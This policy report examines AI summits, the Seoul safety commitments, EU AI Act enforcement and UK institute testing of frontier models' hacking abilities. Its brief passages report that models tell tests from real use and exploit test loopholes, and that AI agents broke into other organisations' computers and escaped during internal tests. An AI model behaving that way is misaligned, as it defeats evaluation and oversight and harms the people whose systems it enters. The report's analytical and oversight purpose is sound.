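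Bitter (2026) gives a more favourable account in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reporting that the leaders also agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common methods of assessment, and that news of an American-led "trusted partner" programme followed. This would be useful progress if it led to joint evaluations. But Macron was expecting progress on access to American models, and wider access does not make a model safer. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judges that the executives' apparent support for cooperation would have pleased the other six members and the partner countries, but finds that the leaders did not address questions about the use of American and Chinese models in other countries.

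### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in the main series, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit: using AI for prosperity and ensuring that it is used safely and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, who used to run the physics laboratory CERN, is the government's delegate for the summit.

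Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants mainly AI ministers rather than heads of government to attend, because he thinks this will make the discussions more concrete. He also hopes to show AI companies that Switzerland is an attractive place to work, as Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports.

### The International AI Safety Report

The longest-lasting product of the summits is a scientific report commissioned by the countries at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it. His team published an interim version before Seoul, the first full edition before Paris and the second before New Delhi. Because the field was moving fast, they also published two short updates between the full editions.

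Governments advise on the report but do not control it. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. Without that step, no government can block an awkward finding in the AI report, but no government has to accept the findings either.

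Britain, China and the EU backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States, which had supported the previous edition, commented on drafts but declined to endorse this one, for reasons that are unclear. The report did not require American approval, so the practical effect was small, but the country with most of the frontier developers no longer endorses the common account of AI's risks.

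The experts conclude that current risk management techniques are improving but still insufficient. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, this is partly because new capabilities are hard to predict, researchers do not understand well how the models work, and companies have commercial reasons not to be open. Testing before release has also become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer may miss a dangerous capability.

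Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover. Most risk management is still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. The experts favour several layers of protection, with testing before release, monitoring afterwards and records of incidents, so that one layer may catch problems that another misses.

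The International AI Safety Reports do not recommend specific policies. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Better evidence would ease the dilemma, but the reports synthesize published research and cannot force developers to release their own evidence.

The report still appears to influence governments. Tanner and colleagues record that participants in a closed expert dialogue in July 2026 said they saw its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk in Chinese AI law. The speakers were anonymous, and Chinese officials could have drawn similar categories from other sources. If the participants are right, the report has given American and Chinese officials some common vocabulary, which they would need for any agreement.

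### The dispute over summits

Defenders of summits point to contacts, institutes and shared facts. Cuéllar suggested that the relationships formed at Bletchley may have mattered as much as the commitments. Many of the ministers were the first in their countries to hold a digital portfolio, and many participants were meeting for the first time. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had helped the British organisers, so he was partly assessing his own institution's work.

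A summit's fixed date can also prompt governments and companies to finish work. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies five days before the Bletchley summit, and the White House issued an order on AI in the same week as the summit. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without it.

It is harder to tell whether the contacts have built trust. The block on Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a discouraging sign. After two and a half years of summits, users in allied countries lost access without notice, and their leaders then had to plead with the US government at a lunch.

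Critics' first complaint is that summits produce texts weak enough for everyone to sign. New Delhi is the clearest example, since a government that "totally" rejected global governance could endorse the result. Before the summit, Bengio expected no treaties from it but said that coordination between countries "can be informal", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. That is a fair reply if a summit is one tool among several, but informal coordination imposes no penalty on a developer that goes ahead because it would lose money by waiting.

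Rösti also defends a modest aim. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that he told a Swiss industry forum the goal for Geneva was a joint declaration, and that he did not want to promise too much or negotiate anything half-finished. In Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*, Swiss members of parliament from every parliamentary group call on the government to go further by putting extreme risks at the centre of the summit and seeking verifiable results.

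The Paris refusals partly support Rösti. Two major AI countries would not sign a text that imposed no obligations, so they probably would not have signed a stricter one for the same hosts. But an agreement on thresholds between the United States, Britain and China would have done more for safety than the 88 endorsements in New Delhi.

A second complaint is that companies get privileged access. At Évian, chief executives advised heads of government on how to govern their own products, and the leaders imposed no duty on them in return. The French hosts had reasons to invite them, since only the developers could say what their unreleased models could do and only they could promise to share them. The conflict of interest remains, even though Altman himself told the leaders that the companies building the most capable systems should not shape the technology's future alone. A government that hears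 mainly from developers will find it hard to distinguish safeguards that are too expensive from those that are merely inconvenient.

In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promises that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's agenda or political results. This addresses only influence through sponsorship. Rösti already wants minimal regulation and wants companies to set their own guidelines for trustworthy AI, so developers would not need to pay to win his support for that position.

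The last complaint is that summits leave out civil society and poorer countries. At Bletchley, only selected civil society groups joined the closed final session with leaders and chief executives. All ten countries that backed the leaders' declaration in Seoul were rich. The British organisers could answer that Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia signed at Bletchley, and that Britain and its partners announced £80 million there for AI projects in Africa. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Rösti called in July 2026 for a process that includes more than governments and companies. His government plans consultations before Geneva that researchers and civil society can join.

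Of the summits, New Delhi did the most to address poorer countries' concerns. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, praised India for rejecting the idea that AI is only a race between America and China. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, credited India with amplifying underrepresented voices and promised continuity in Geneva, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

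Wider membership may leave less room for frontier safety. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 and open to all 193 member states, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government whose citizens have little access to AI has good reason for that ranking. But it would be unfair to blame poorer countries for the shift away from safety, because France had already moved the summit in that direction in Paris, and the United States wanted it to go further.

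Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, trace much of the weakness to how the series works. Bengio is a co-author, so the criticism comes from people who want the summits to succeed. Each host sets its own agenda, the rules are informal, and only an improvised secretariat carries work from one meeting to the next. Seoul's thresholds fit this diagnosis, because South Korea and Britain could start the work but had no way to make France finish it.

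Rösti wants the Geneva declaration to be developed further at the following year's summit, hosted by the United Arab Emirates. He faces the same difficulty, because nothing obliges the Emirates to take it up.

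## The safety commitments companies made in Seoul, and the European Union's binding rules

The ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 left the thresholds for dangerous AI to a later summit, which never set them. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to set their own thresholds, and the British and South Korean governments announced those promises on 21 May. On the same day, the EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act, which legally requires developers to manage much the same risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act, while a company that breaks its Seoul promise still risks little more than criticism.

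### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the commitments in a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute come from the United Arab Emirates. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Zhipu (Z.ai) from China. Four more companies joined later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

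Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The companies also agreed on what they would do under these frameworks:

1. assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
3. explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
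4. set out what they would do if a model reached one
5. keep improving their methods
6. assign people and money to the work
7. publish how they were carrying all this out
8. explain what part governments and other outsiders played in checking it.

The most demanding promise is in the fourth point, where companies agree, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds. A company could therefore have to abandon a product after spending heavily on it.

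Other provisions weaken this promise considerably. Each company sets its own thresholds and has to consult its home government only "as appropriate". It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. The companies' approaches to all eight points "may evolve" as long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them. Read literally, this clause lets a company drop even the promise not to deploy, if it does so openly. A stricter reading is that only the approach may change and the company must still manage its risks effectively, but no court or agency is responsible for deciding between the two readings.

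### How many companies kept their word

The companies' promise to publish safety frameworks by a set deadline is the easiest to check. A month after the deadline, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frameworks. In its December 2025 update, METR still counted twelve, out of the twenty companies that had signed by then.

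METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight signatories. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Every leading American developer had published something.

Counting frameworks treats a vague one the same as a rigorous one. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, an online comment on frameworks published around the deadline, objected that the frameworks let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse or if keeping them was commercially inconvenient. The commenter, who also kept a public report card on the Seoul promises, asked whether a policy with such disclaimers fulfils a commitment.

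Graded studies are meant to measure quality. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. The table compares the companies' scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
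|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | – | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | F |
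| Mistral | Yes | – | F (0.33) | F |

Signing the commitments was a poor guide to a company's conduct. Mistral signed but scored below DeepSeek, which did not, and Z.ai, another signatory, scored about as badly as Alibaba, which had not signed. Six of the seven companies in both editions improved slightly, but the institute changed its indicators in between, so small differences mean little.

The reviewers' detailed criticisms are more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute finds, on its page for the index, that frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without top executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, so its thresholds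 do not bind it in practice.

The institute grades strictly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is fair for ordinary business use, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

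*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reached a similar result by a different method. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight earlier promises, made to the US government from 2023. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have security measures it keeps secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, which is a serious weakness in any promise that nobody has the right to check.

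The G7's Hiroshima scheme partly addresses this problem. G7 members agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' accounts of how they follow it. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. They all answer the same questionnaire, so their accounts are easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks. But companies choose whether to report, and the OECD does not audit their answers.

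### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model yet. It did not publish a model card at the time, the document in which developers usually report a model's limitations and safety test results. Google told TechCrunch in April that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model internally. It published a six-page card about three weeks after the release, and more detailed results later.

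In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. According to TIME, Google replied that it was honouring those promises and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

The letter's case was good on the purpose of the promises but weaker on their wording. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting after a release, so Google could be weeks late without missing a written date, though the text also makes no exception for experimental releases. A card published after people have started using a model can't help outsiders judge whether releasing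 it was safe.

The dispute ended without a ruling because nobody had the authority to issue one. The British government had announced the promises but had no legal power to order Google to publish anything.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. In it the company pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with a promise to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company has revised the policy four more times since Version 3.0, according to METR's *Published company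 policies*.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its rivals raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most capable models. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could achieve the strictest safeguards by itself.

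The argument is coherent because in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is careful while its rival goes fast gets the worst result, and a unilateral pledge to pause commits it to that result. Anthropic also announced and explained the change, as the Seoul text requires. A company that admits it will not pause alone is more useful to governments than one that makes an unconditional promise to pause and then breaks it.

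However, if every developer adopted the new condition, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of racing, the leader takes the greatest risks when the race is close. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, the promise that would have cost them the most. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the institute's reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies themselves, which still require risk assessments and safeguards.

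### The European code and the law behind it

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The legal threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies above it at five to fifteen worldwide.

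The Act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can fulfil them. It contains one commitment on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security.

Companies helped to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants from business, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts. Model developers also met the experts in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the developers privileged access.

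The effect on the text is hard to establish. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments for the most advanced models, six more than the final version, but the drafters may have merged some. That draft also left out numerical performance indicators, and its chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. The drafters needed help from developers, who alone knew which tests they could run and how long these took, but who also had an interest in easy tests.

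Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list has 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list includes none of the best-known Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews, the company argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe's approach to AI was mistaken.

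Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that signs can show compliance by following the Code, and the European Commission will focus on checking that it does. A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance in some other way. Signing therefore affects how a company shows that it meets its obligations, whereas a company that did not sign in Seoul had made no commitments at all. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, expects non-signatories to receive more requests for information and to have to answer them in greater detail, which gives them a modest reason to sign.

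| | Seoul commitments | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that signed | All that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| Who sets the limits on risk | Each company | Each company, under duties the Commission enforces |
| Who can demand evidence | Nobody | The Commission's AI Office |
| Consequence of a breach | Criticism | A fine, or an order to change or withdraw the model |
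| Can a company leave? | Yes | It can leave the Code, but not the Act while it sells in the EU |

Under the Code, as under the Seoul text, a signatory must set out in advance which systemic risks it considers acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. Anthropic has signed the Code, so this rule still applies to it in Europe despite its retreat from the pledge to pause. But Anthropic sets its own criteria, and how strict the rule is will depend on how willing the Commission is to challenge weak ones.

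### How large a fine can be

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is that turnover, the maximum fine is therefore

*F* = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million.

The fixed sum of €15 million equals 3% of turnover when turnover is €500 million. Below that level the fixed sum applies, and above it the percentage applies. A developer with €100 million in turnover could owe €15 million, or 15% of its sales, while one with €20 billion could owe €600 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

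A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to supply requested information or supplying misleading information, refusing a corrective measure, and denying the Commission access to a model. Christoph puts the maximum for withholding information or access at 1% or €7.5 million, but the article applies the same 3% maximum to all four. With a lower maximum for withholding, a company might find it cheaper to conceal a violation than to disclose it.

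The maximum fine of 3% of a year's turnover equals about eleven days of sales. If a company thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, its expected fine would be 0.75% of turnover, or less than three days of sales. The burden is even lighter for a fast-growing company. If its turnover has tripled since the previous year, the maximum fine is only 1% of its current sales. A developer that expected to earn more than the fine by releasing a model early could still profit from breaking the law.

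A developer that mismanages a catastrophic risk faces less than half the maximum fine the Act sets for breaking its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover or €35 million.

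Exclusion from the European market may be a stronger threat to frontier developers than a fine. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can budget for a fine, but it would lose its European customers for as long as a withdrawal order lasted. A withdrawal would also have a downside for the Commission, because European businesses and public services might lose a tool they rely on.

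### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and propose fines. If the documents are not enough to settle a question, the office can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine the model. The law firm Sorainen reported that the Commission had adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July.

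The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers, a complaint tool and a panel of 60 independent experts. The whistleblower channel may be especially valuable, because staff are often the only people outside management who know that their company has skipped a test.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the Commission's supervision before August as very cooperative.

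The first hard case concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Act required the companies to answer, which the Seoul commitments would not have done, and the Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

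In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It has not yet announced a fine under these rules.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during internal tests. But Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, and Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to do so. If a court applied the exemption, European law would do little to regulate a model before release, when its developer understands it least.

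The AI Office is also short of people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and expects its first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

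American pressure makes this harder. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would target two of America's most prominent AI companies. The Commission has not denied either company access to the European market, and there is no public evidence that it has delayed a case because of Trump's threats. But it must now weigh the risk of a trade dispute before imposing any large fine, which a purely domestic regulator would not have to do.

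The AI Act may still prove effective despite slow progress so far. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks the early investigations still persuaded platforms to take compliance more seriously.

### Did the promises help or delay the law?

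EU legislators had agreed on the text of the AI Act before companies made the Seoul promises, so the promises were more useful for filling in the Act's details. By the time the drafters finished the Code, twelve companies had published frameworks with thresholds and safeguards, and the Code calls for a very similar one. California took up the idea in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislatures can more easily require a document that leading companies already produce, because those companies can hardly claim that producing it is impossible.

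The law also influenced what companies did voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines for such documents approached. In the same period, four of the five companies weakened their pledges to pause, which were voluntary.

There is some evidence that voluntary commitments have delayed binding rules in Britain. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Computer Weekly asked the British government in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory rules, after reports that three of four developers had not yet given its testing institute the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", citing new promises in response to a question about earlier ones that companies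 had reportedly not kept. One reply to a journalist cannot show that ministers would otherwise have legislated, but it illustrates how a voluntary commitment can take the place of a law.

The promises therefore seem to have helped legislators who already intended to act, and to have given those who did not a reason to wait. Britain and South Korea could have weakened that reason by setting a date in Seoul after which they would legislate if companies fell short. They set no such date, so neither government was bound by a deadline to respond when eight of the twenty signatories still had no adequate framework at the end of 2025.

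## Testing of models by government institutes in several countries

Under the Seoul commitments and the European code, each company mostly assesses its own models. A government institute can assess them independently, but only if it can use them. In November 2023, six months before the Seoul summit, governments and developers agreed at Bletchley Park that states should test new models before release.

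### What the Bletchley agreement promised

Ten countries and the EU reached the agreement with developers on 2 November, the second day of the summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the countries as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The developers were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that China was absent on the second day.

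The companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models, according to the UK government's summary of the summit. Nobody specified how early a company would hand over a model, which version it would provide or how long testers would have access. The governments' commitments were just as loose. They would "plan" to invest in testing, depending on their circumstances, and to share results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so securely.

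The agreement also gave the leading role to a developer's home country. Governments accepted a growing responsibility for outside testing of models "developed within their countries", with help from like-minded governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies were American, so this wording implied that the United States would be the main tester and Britain a partner. In practice, Britain acted first and built the larger institute.

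Britain launched its institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the summit. In the same week, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one, now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies were reportedly slow to give AISI the early access to models they had promised. CAISI began working with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with both companies and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

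### How an institute tests a foreign company's model

An institute needs the company's consent before it can test a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Only legislation could give it that power.

The institute and the company then have to agree on which version of the model to test, which depends on what they want to learn. To find out what a model can do, AISI runs it with some safety filters disabled, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack would otherwise appear harmless even if a determined user could get around the refusal. To find out whether the filters work, testers leave them on and try to defeat them, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the US government,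 AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the company's model Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests.

No international rule sets a minimum time for testing. The American executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after companies lobbied (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Hard tests are slow, and on AISI's newest one, half of the successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took longer than 42.6 hours. An institute can start several runs at once, but its staff still need to study what the model did in each.

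AISI's best-documented tests concern hacking. It builds simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, and has a model pursue a goal, such as taking control of the network, without human help. Other tests are short, separate hacking puzzles, which are quicker to run but do not show whether a model can carry out a long attack.

After the tests, AISI often publishes a summary and a technical report. The Bletchley agreement does not require AISI to publish, or the company to act on the findings. AISI cannot delay a release, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Under British law, a developer can therefore launch on the planned day even if the results are alarming.

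### What AISI found in Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI published its evaluation that month. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take human experts around 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that the model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

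A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in three of ten. A test of one version may therefore understate the capabilities of the model customers receive if the developer keeps training it after the test.

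Even the newer Mythos results did not show how a model would cope with a well-defended network. Quinn had pointed out this limit of the April test in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*. AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The builders hardened it against attack and did not deliberately leave a way in. The model starts with no login details and has to obtain a code that gives it control of the research computers.

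AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Cyber range | Successful runs | Plausible true success rate |
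|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The last column shows how much uncertainty so few runs leave. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is

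C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. The column leaves out any *p* that would give a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than a 2.5% chance. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lowest value left solves *p*^12 = 0.025, so *p* is about 0.74.

The ranges for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap so much that the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is too consistent to be luck.

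It is less certain whether the Astra models could break into a real company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one Windows security feature was switched off for technical reasons. A mistake in the range's router also let the models skip part of the attack. But the test may have understated the models' abilities in other ways, because a larger budget or a human guide could have helped them. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

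The timing of the Zero Energy result also shows a weakness of testing before release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began to roll it out in early September, but announced the model's success on a hardened network three months later. An institute can measure only the capabilities that its existing tests are hard enough to reveal, and developers may release several models while it builds a harder test.

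### The network of institutes

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand risks and suggest solutions. The network tries to make its members' tests comparable so that one country can rely on another's results.

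The institutes' joint exercises have avoided the question of access by using models whose weights were already public. In the first exercise, in late 2024, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a later one, they tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found them somewhat weaker outside English. In a third, they tested AI agents.

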